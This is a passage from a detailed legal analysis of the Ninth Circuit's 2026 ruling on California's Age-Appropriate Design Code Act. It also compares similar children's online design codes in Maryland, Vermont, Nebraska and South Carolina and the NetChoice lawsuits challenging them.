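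A federal judge has also refused to block SB 976 for individual companies, calling personalised feeds a "mirror" of users' interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The companies were Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The California Act's limit on profiling raises much the same free-speech question, but the 2026 panel did not have to decide it because it found that limit too vague.

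### Age estimation

Freeman thought that both of the Act's options, estimating users' ages or giving everyone children's protections, burdened speech. To estimate ages, she reasoned, companies would have to collect information that people might not want to share. Stacie Rumenap of the charity Stop Child Predators had predicted that companies would build up "a trove of sensitive data" about children and that some of it would inevitably leak. Freeman compared giving everyone children's protections to limiting every user to material suitable for a seven-year-old.

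The panel said the rule does not mention restricting content. A news site that chose to protect everyone would have to apply children's privacy settings and location limits to adult readers, but it could still publish the same war reporting. That option is also less burdensome now than when Freeman considered it, because the same ruling kept the Act's main limits on data use blocked.

On privacy, the panel faulted Freeman for assuming that every method of age estimation requires new data. California had offered evidence of methods that don't, and the judges in the SB 976 case had noted that NetChoice's members can check ages "in the background". Freeman had considered some of the state's evidence, in which Dr Egelman described a French report on using outside firms to estimate ages and a prototype that reveals no other identifying data. Freeman answered that an outside firm's check could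 be just as intrusive and that there was no evidence American companies could get the prototype. The panel did not respond to those points. Using existing data doesn't remove the privacy problem, since a company may still have to analyse adults' accounts to work out which users are children. A separate rule, now in force, forbids companies from reusing personal information collected for age estimation.

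NetChoice also relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that makes visitors to adult websites prove their age with government identification or transaction records. The Court recognised that the law incidentally burdens adults' right to see that material. The panel rightly distinguished Texas's age check, which people must pass before they can see anything, from California's age estimation, which doesn't control access. The panel was less convincing when it quoted the Court's remark that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", because the Texas case was about sexual material that a state may keep from minors, while California's rule covers services whose content children are entitled to see.

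The panel lifted the injunction on age estimation but left NetChoice one promising argument. How certain an age estimate must be depends on the risks of a company's "data management practices". The panel had used the eight questions to interpret that phrase in the DPIA duty. If it means the same here, a company would have to consider harmful content before it knew how accurate its age estimates must be. But the age rule does not refer to the DPIA provisions, so the phrase may have its ordinary meaning. Freeman must now decide which meaning applies, and the panel suggested she also consider whether the option of protecting everyone reduces any burden on speech.

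### Data use and dark patterns

The panel left the injunction against five rules in place because it agreed with NetChoice that they were probably too vague. NetChoice did not have to catalogue businesses to make this claim, which depended on whether the rules' wording gave fair notice of what the law forbids.

The Act's test for using a child's data is whether the use is "materially detrimental". California said this meant "meaningful harm" to a child's physical or mental state, or to overall health and happiness, and gave the examples of connecting a child with an abuser or recommending tobacco. The panel thought those cases too easy and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The rule also refers to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of one. If a video app's recommendations keep a 15-year-old up late, the Act offers no way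 to tell whether the harm is "material".

The limits on profiling, unnecessary data collection and the reuse of data make an exception for practices in "the best interests of children". California argued that its courts routinely use this standard in custody, guardianship and delinquency cases. The panel replied that a family court applies it to one child, with detailed evidence about that child's life, and that California's courts reject bright-line rules in such cases. A company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service, without the facts a court would use to apply the standard.

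California also responded that the "reason to know" standard in the rule on detrimental use protects companies that have no knowledge of any harm. It cited *United States v. Jae Gab Kim* (2006), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a law against possessing a chemical with reasonable cause to believe that someone would use it to make illegal drugs. What the defendant had to have reason to believe was clear in that case, but under the California Act a company could know exactly how autoplay affects a child and still not know whether the effect counts as material detriment.

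The ban on dark patterns failed for the same reason. The Act defines dark patterns, but the panel said the definition does not help a company tell which harms to a child are serious enough.

The panel's reasoning works well for "materially detrimental" but less well for the three rules where the disputed wording is in an exception. A company can understand a ban on collecting data it doesn't need without knowing what "best interests" means, and it can avoid relying on the exception if it is unsure what the exception covers. The panel did not discuss this. It also kept the whole dark-patterns rule blocked, although NetChoice had told Freeman that its vagueness challenge did not extend to the parts about leading children to hand over data or give up privacy protections. The rule on default privacy settings has the same "best interests" exception but is in force because NetChoice did not challenge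 it separately the second time.

### The 90-day cure period

The 2024 ruling had blocked the cure period along with the DPIA duties, and the parties disagreed about whether the remaining rules could remain in force without the cure period. Under California law, that depends partly on whether legislators would have preferred the rest of the Act to no Act.

NetChoice pointed to the bill's last month in the legislature:

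- On 1 August 2022 a version with no cure period went to the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where the committee holds bills with significant costs.
- On 11 August an amendment added a 45-day cure period.
- On 22 August another amendment doubled it to 90 days, and both houses passed the bill by the end of the month.

Assemblymember Wicks had pointed out the cure period when she presented the final text. Freeman concluded that legislators had the chance to pass the bill without one but did not take it.

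The panel did not think the order of events showed why the bill passed. The August amendments had also changed the rules on age estimation and dark patterns, and exempted broadband, telecommunications and physical products. Freeman's account supports NetChoice somewhat more than the panel allowed, because she found no other significant change in the 22 August version. Even so, a preference for a 90-day cure period over a 45-day one doesn't show that legislators would have rejected the bill without one, especially when nobody voted against it on either floor.

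NetChoice also said that losing the cure period turned the Act into a "punitive, strict liability regime". The panel was doubtful, since the state would apparently still have to prove negligence or intent. The panel lifted the injunction on the rest of the Act and sent the question back to Freeman. For now, companies must obey the revived rules, and the Attorney General can sue them without warning. They lost the right to a warning because NetChoice's challenge to the DPIA succeeded.

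### What is in force

According to Wiley Rein's *April 3 Update* (2026), the revived rules took effect on 3 April 2026, when the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect.

| Provision | District court, Sept 2023 | Appeal, Aug 2024 | District court, Mar 2025 | Appeal, Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA duties and cure period | Blocked | Blocked | Still blocked | Still blocked; not at issue |
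| Coverage definition | Blocked with whole Act | Block lifted | Ground for blocking whole Act | Block lifted |
| Age estimation | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked (speech) | Block lifted |
| Default privacy; child-friendly language | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked with whole Act | Block lifted |
| Enforcing published policies | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked (speech and vagueness) | Disputed |
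| Four limits on data use | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked (vagueness) | Still blocked |
| Dark patterns | Blocked | Block lifted | Blocked (vagueness) | Still blocked |
| Tracking signals, privacy tools, precise location, reuse of age data | Blocked with whole Act | Block lifted | Blocked with whole Act | Block lifted |

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to enforce published policies is in force, and the question remains open until a court clarifies it. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, lists the duty as blocked because California did not appeal that part of Freeman's order. Wiley Rein's *April 3 Update* lists it as in force. The panel gives Marmor some support by saying in a footnote that the challenge to this duty is "not at issue in this appeal", but its conclusion supports Wiley Rein, since it keeps the 2025 injunction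 for five rules only and vacates "the remainder". Wiley Rein has the better argument on the wording alone, because Freeman issued one order against the whole Act and the panel preserved only five parts of it. Still, it would be odd for the panel to revive, without giving a reason, a rule that California had not tried to save.

Both sides claimed to have won. Bonta called the ruling "a critical win" (Swift, 2026, *Much of Calif. kids' code can go into effect, Ninth Circuit says*). According to NetChoice, five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked, and the court agreed that "a majority" of the law was unconstitutional. The five-of-six count is right for the individual rules before the panel, but it omits NetChoice's failed challenge to the Act as a whole. "A majority" is harder to defend, because nine of the Act's 18 numbered duties and prohibitions are blocked, eight are in force,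 and the policy duty is in dispute. The blocks are also preliminary, so no court has finally held any of these rules unconstitutional. NetChoice describes the age-estimation rule as "hanging by a thread", but the panel could not say on the existing record that the rule violated the First Amendment on its face.

EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) describes the injunction as reversed "in large part". That is fair by number of rules, but the five that the panel kept blocked include the limits on profiling and manipulative design, which most directly affect how an app treats a child. The rules now in force mostly concern age estimation, settings, notices and location.

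It is unclear whether NetChoice has asked Freeman for a third injunction. NetChoice's own timeline of the case ends with the March ruling. Marmor noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge, and thought the Act might remain unenforceable for some time. It is also unclear whether Bonta has used the revived rules against any company. AB 2246 repeals the wording that both sides based their arguments on, so a lasting injunction would have to address the new text.

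## How Maryland, Vermont and other states changed the model

Four more states have enacted age-appropriate design codes: Maryland in 2024, Nebraska and Vermont in 2025, and South Carolina, the fifth state according to Wilson Sonsini's *South Carolina Becomes Fifth State to Enact Age-Appropriate Design Code Law* (2026). Maryland kept the most of California's text. Its legislature passed the law in April 2024, after Judge Freeman's first injunction but before the Ninth Circuit held that California's requirement for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) probably violated the First Amendment. The three later laws do not require DPIAs.

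| | California (2022 text) | Maryland | Nebraska | Vermont | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Likely to be accessed by children" | "Reasonably likely to be accessed by children" | Service knows a user is a minor | At least 2% of audience are minors, or service directed to children | Service knows a user is a minor, or COPPA treats it as directed to children |
| Risk report | DPIA | DPIA | None | None | Yearly public report by an outside auditor |
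| General duty | None binding | "Best interests of children" | None | "Minimum duty of care" | "Reasonable care" |
| Age checks | Estimate ages or protect everyone | No age-gating required | No extra data collection required | Age assurance under state rules | None required |
| Children's data | Limits, with "best interests" exceptions | Use must fit "best interests" | Minimum the service needs | Only what the service needs | Minimum the service needs |
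| Maximum penalty | $2,500 or $7,500 per child | $2,500 or $7,500 per child | $50,000 per violation | $10,000 per violation | Triple the financial damages |
| Start date | 1 July 2024 for most rules | 1 October 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 5 February 2026 |

### Maryland's Kids Code

Maryland's law, usually called the Kids Code, applies to for-profit companies that have more than $25 million in annual revenue, handle the data of 50,000 consumers (half of California's figure), or earn at least half their revenue from selling personal data. The Maryland federal district court's opinion in *NetChoice v. Brown* lists six criteria for deciding whether children are "reasonably likely" to use a product, and a product needs to meet only one.

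Five of Maryland's six criteria for whether the law covers a product come from California. Maryland left out California's criterion about cartoons, music and other design elements that interest children. The Ninth Circuit later said that applying that criterion might require looking at content. Maryland added a criterion for a company that "knows or should have known that a user is a child". Read literally, that wording could bring a whole product under the law because of a single child whose age the company should have noticed.

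The larger change concerns children's best interests. California's legislators had moved that duty into a statement of purpose, over the wishes of 5Rights. Maryland has a similar statement, but it also defined the phrase and built its working rules on it. Under the definition, a company's use of children's data, or its design of a product, must not benefit the company "to the detriment of children" and must not result in any of these harms:

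- reasonably foreseeable and material physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
- a highly offensive intrusion on children's reasonable expectation of privacy
- discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, disability or sex

The definition joins its two parts with "and", so it is unclear whether a company fails the test by doing either thing or only by doing both.

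A company may not process children's data or profile children in a way that conflicts with this standard. The ban on dark patterns also uses this standard, and separately covers interfaces that lead children to hand over unexpected data or get around privacy protections.

In the DPIA, a company must assess whether it has met the same standard. For each product that children are reasonably likely to use, it must identify why it uses their data, decide whether the design is consistent with their best interests, and describe the steps it "has taken and will take" to comply. It must review the report within 90 days of a material change in how the product processes data. Maryland organised the assessment around kinds of harm, whereas California had explicitly required companies to address "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". But Maryland's list of factors ends with "any other factor" suggesting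 that a product isn't in children's best interests, which could still require companies to consider content.

Maryland also copied California's rule that a company has a right to notice and a chance to fix a violation only if it has substantially complied with the assessment duties. That rule caused trouble in California. If a court blocked Maryland's DPIA requirement, it would then have to decide what happens to that right, as Freeman must in California.

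Common Sense, which was a co-source of the California bill with 5Rights, submitted testimony in support of Maryland's bill, as did the children's advocacy group Fairplay and bereaved parents. Attorney General Anthony Brown and two of his assistants later cited this testimony in court for its account of compulsive use, eating disorders and sexual exploitation, and of products that keep children online so that advertisers can reach them (Brown, Feldman and Finberg (2025), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*).

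### NetChoice v. Brown

NetChoice sued on 3 February 2025. NetChoice (2025) calls the law a "Speech Code" that would make websites either restrict speech or check everyone's age. Its amended complaint, filed that April, makes eight claims. Four are First Amendment challenges to the best-interests standard, the coverage definition, the DPIA, and the limits on data, dark patterns and monitoring. Two others challenge that standard and definition as too vague. In the last two, NetChoice argues that COPPA and Section 230 override the law.

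Maryland asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the Kids Code regulates companies' data practices and product design, neither of which is speech. Brown and colleagues argued that the First Amendment applies only if expressive conduct triggered the law or if the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. They pointed to clauses under which the Kids Code does not require companies to censor third-party content or use age-gating, and does not stop a child from deliberately searching for something. They added that NetChoice had never alleged that the law would make any content wholly unavailable.

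The argument is strong for some rules, such as a ban on collecting a child's precise location, which has little to do with what anyone publishes. It is weaker for rules on profiling, because many of NetChoice's members use profiles to decide which posts or films to show, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that selecting and presenting content can be speech.

On 24 November 2025, Judge Richard Bennett refused to dismiss any of the eight claims. At that stage, a judge accepts the challenger's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. Freeman had predicted who was likely to win, but Bennett made no finding on the merits. He said the Kids Code "remains in effect" while the case continues.

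On speech, Bennett found it plausible that companies need data to curate content and that judging whether a use of data serves children means judging the content it produces. He did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, but noted that even intermediate scrutiny would normally require evidence that the law doesn't burden far more speech than necessary, and he had very little evidence. The clauses disclaiming censorship didn't settle whether the law burdens speech, since a law can do so whatever legislators intended.

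Bennett followed the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on California's DPIA requirement, which he called "remarkably similar" to Maryland's. Maryland's lawyers argued that companies would not have to change how they moderate content. He replied that a company that recorded a failure to meet the standard might have to change its service or risk the penalty for an intentional violation. Eric Goldman had made much the same objection to California's assessments.

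The vagueness claims survived because NetChoice identified terms that a company might be unable to apply. The Kids Code doesn't define "detriment" or specify how to weigh it against a company's benefit, and it sets one standard for children of every age. Bennett cited Freeman's 2025 ruling against California's best-interests wording. He also accepted that a "significant number of children" might mean a share of the audience or a headcount, and noted that similar laws elsewhere had defined the phrase.

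Bennett was more receptive to the claims about federal law than Freeman had been in 2023. He pointed out that COPPA generally requires actual knowledge that a user is a child, while Maryland can penalise a company that should have known. On Section 230, he thought the duty to act in children's best interests could force companies to change how they present other people's posts. He left both questions undecided until the factual record was fuller.

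Maryland's objection to NetChoice's right to sue for its members may prove more important. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to let NetChoice bring as-applied claims against SB 976, California's law on algorithmic feeds, because individual companies would have to take part. Bennett cited that ruling but let the as-applied claims proceed, at least for now. With those claims, NetChoice would not have to catalogue every business that the Kids Code covers.

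The March 2026 ruling in California partly helps each side. The law firm Goodwin argues in *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code Is Now in Force* (2026) that Maryland is more exposed than South Carolina because it uses the "best interests" wording that the Ninth Circuit found too vague. Goodwin is right about the exposure, but its comparison omits Maryland's definition. "Severe and reasonably foreseeable" harm is clearer to a company than California's undefined phrase was, although "detriment" remains as open to interpretation as before. Maryland also relies more heavily on "best interests" than California, where the phrase mostly appeared in exceptions. A ruling against it in Maryland would therefore remove the basis of the DPIA and much of the law's control over data. But the ruling on California's coverage definition helps Maryland, whose definition is very similar. Neither ruling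 binds Bennett, because Maryland is in the Fourth Circuit.

In July 2026 Bennett let NetChoice add a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. According to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026), NetChoice argues that websites would have to either collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules outside the state. Bennett held only that the claim met the low standard of not being clearly frivolous.

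The November ruling kept the 1 April 2026 deadline for the first DPIAs. Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies have complied, because the Attorney General's office can request the assessments but cannot release them under the state's public records law.

### Vermont's duty of care

Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed a design code in 2024 over First Amendment concerns and signed a second one on 12 June 2025, according to Ungovr's *Vermont*, a tracker of state internet laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

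Vermont's law covers businesses that earn most of their revenue online if their services are directed to children or if minors aged 2 to 17 make up at least 2% of their audience, according to the law firm DRM's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*. This threshold settles the question about percentages and headcounts that Bennett raised in Maryland, though a company still has to know what share of its audience are minors. The law's duties apply to users whom the business actually knows to be minors or labels as minors using methods set out in the state's rules (Hunton's *Vermont Enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code*).

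Vermont adopted a "minimum duty of care" in place of California's DPIA and best-interests exceptions. The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) requires that a company's use of a minor's data and the design of its service not result in reasonably foreseeable emotional distress, reasonably foreseeable compulsive use, or discrimination. Under the statute, the "content of the media viewed by a covered minor" cannot establish any of these harms, and companies don't have to block any piece or category of media.

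Those clauses address the Ninth Circuit's objection that California's law made companies judge which material might harm a child. If a 15-year-old watched distressing videos until three in the morning, Vermont could not base its case on the videos. It would have to show that autoplay, notifications or some other part of the design led to the distress or the compulsive use. Design can be separated from content in cases of compulsive use, since a feature can keep a teenager watching almost anything. This is harder with emotional distress, where a court may struggle to distinguish the effect of the recommendation system from the effect of the content it recommended.

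The duty is also strict in that the section gives no defence to a company that took reasonable care but failed to avoid the listed results. The word "foreseeable" does, however, limit what the company must anticipate.

The rest of the law keeps California's emphasis on privacy. A service must give minors the highest privacy settings by default, and it may collect or share a minor's data only if it needs the data to provide that minor with a service (Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code*).

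Vermont let Attorney General Charity Clark set the methods of age assurance, its term for working out which users are minors. The law firm Benesch notes that the statute directs her to put users' privacy above accuracy when she reviews those methods. California had instead tied the required accuracy to the risks of a company's data practices. Clark published final rules in October 2026.

NetChoice sued in November. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports its complaint that the rules leave unclear what counts as "commercially reasonable" age assurance and offer no safe harbour to a company that picks one method over another. NetChoice expects companies to respond by collecting sensitive information from every user. It also says the law would force websites to police speech and displace parents' decisions. The article, dated 27 November, includes no reply from Clark.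 If the state defends the duty of care as a rule about design, the clauses on content will be its best evidence.

NetChoice also makes a new argument, that the limits on minors' data bar a website from using information about a minor to tailor its service, which could prevent the site from finding and removing underage accounts. That would be an odd result for a child-safety law, and a court might avoid it by treating the removal of such accounts as something the service needs to do.

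Vermont exempts businesses whose main purpose is journalism, which addresses the prediction in California that news organisations would shut out under-18s. But a law that treats some publishers differently can be challenged for discriminating between speakers, and Freeman was troubled by a similar feature of California's law in 2023.

NetChoice also relies on court rulings that blocked a similar code in California. Only parts of that code are still blocked, and the rulings on those parts concerned a data protection impact assessment requirement and wording that Vermont did not adopt.

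### Nebraska and South Carolina

Senator Carolyn Bosn introduced Nebraska's code at the request of Governor Jim Pillen. According to CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025), she was drawn to California's law because she saw it as dealing with "product design" rather than "content moderation", and she set out to write a version that met the constitutional objections.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act* (2025) leaves out most of what NetChoice had attacked. It requires no data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and has no best-interests standard or general duty to prevent harm. It protects users whom a company knows to be under 18. "Actual knowledge" includes any age the company has assigned to a user for marketing, so a company that sells advertisers an audience of 15-year-olds can't claim to believe that those users are adults.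 Companies don't have to collect extra data to comply.

The remaining requirements in Nebraska's law are mostly controls. Minors must be able to switch off features such as infinite scroll and rewards for frequent visits, and to choose a chronological feed. Companies may not send them notifications between 10pm and 6am, or between 8am and 4pm on weekdays during the school year. The ban on dark patterns covers designs that impair a minor's "autonomy, decision-making, or choice", whether or not they harm the child. Leaving out harm avoids the wording that made California's ban too vague, but it also makes Nebraska's ban wider.

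The original text of Nebraska's law covered a service only if it had more than $25 million in revenue, handled the data of at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, and earned at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. A company that got most of its revenue from subscriptions would have been exempt, whatever its size. Maryland requires a company to meet only one of the three thresholds.

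Nebraska's legislators amended the state's design code in 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Nebraska Makes Last-Minute Changes To Age Appropriate Online Design Code Act*, explains that the revised law covers companies that meet several criteria, including earning most of their revenue from online services and processing the data of more than 50,000 consumers. The amendments, due to take effect on 17 July 2026, also extended the law to autoplay, counts of likes and views, and features that imitate human conversation to build intimacy. The Attorney General could seek penalties from 1 July. Thomas expected a court challenge. Nebraska's 2025 law on parental consent and monitoring for social media is separate from the code.

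South Carolina took more from other kinds of law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests in *Paradigm Shift in the Palmetto State* that the state may have moved away from the design-code model altogether. The *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (2026) requires companies to use "reasonable care" in handling minors' data and designing their services to prevent listed harms, including compulsive use, severe psychological harm and identity theft. The law covers charities as well as businesses. A covered service must let every user switch off features such as infinite scroll and opt out of personalised recommendations, and it must turn these protections on by default for users it knows are minors. A service that counts as directed to children under COPPA must treat every user as a minor unless it actually knows that the user is an adult.

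Under Vermont's law, the content a minor views cannot establish harm. South Carolina's enacted text has no such clause, although Goodwin says it does. It instead limits "harm" to harms for which Section 230 allows liability, and protects users' freedom to search for what they like. South Carolina therefore has a weaker answer than Vermont if NetChoice argues that the duty makes companies judge content. As Goodwin correctly notes, South Carolina's duty also lacks the words "reasonably foreseeable", which limit Vermont's.

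The state replaced the DPIA with a yearly public report by an independent auditor on a service's design features, data practices, algorithms and handling of reports of harm. Most of this resembles the alternative that the Ninth Circuit suggested in 2024, which was to require disclosures that don't refer to harmful content. The reports give the public information that California's confidential assessments would not have, but they may also expose trade secrets, as Goodwin warns.

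Companies that break the law owe three times the financial damage they cause and have no right to fix a violation first. Their officers and employees can be held personally liable for "wilful and wanton" violations. Dark patterns also count as an unfair trade practice, so individuals who lose money because of them can sue.

5Rights promotes the South Carolina code on its website and stresses its unanimous support (5Rights Foundation's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code*). The House voted 112–0 for the bill in January 2026, but it had passed an earlier version by 89 to 14. The page is evidence that 5Rights backed the law, but not that it drafted the bill or lobbied for it as it had in California.

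NetChoice sued on 9 February 2026, four days after the governor signed the law, and asked for a preliminary injunction a month later. In April, EPIC filed a brief supporting the state (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center in Support of Defendant*, 2026). The request was still pending in July, according to Ungovr's *South Carolina*, and the first audit reports were due by then.

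Courts have disagreed about other state laws on children's use of social media, none of them design codes. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that would have limited under-16s to an hour a day on each platform (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026)). An appeal could produce a ruling that binds the courts in Maryland and South Carolina, which are in the same circuit. In June the Sixth Circuit restored Ohio's parental-consent law (ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026)), which undercuts one of the decisions Freeman followed in 2025. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a similar Georgia law (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026)).
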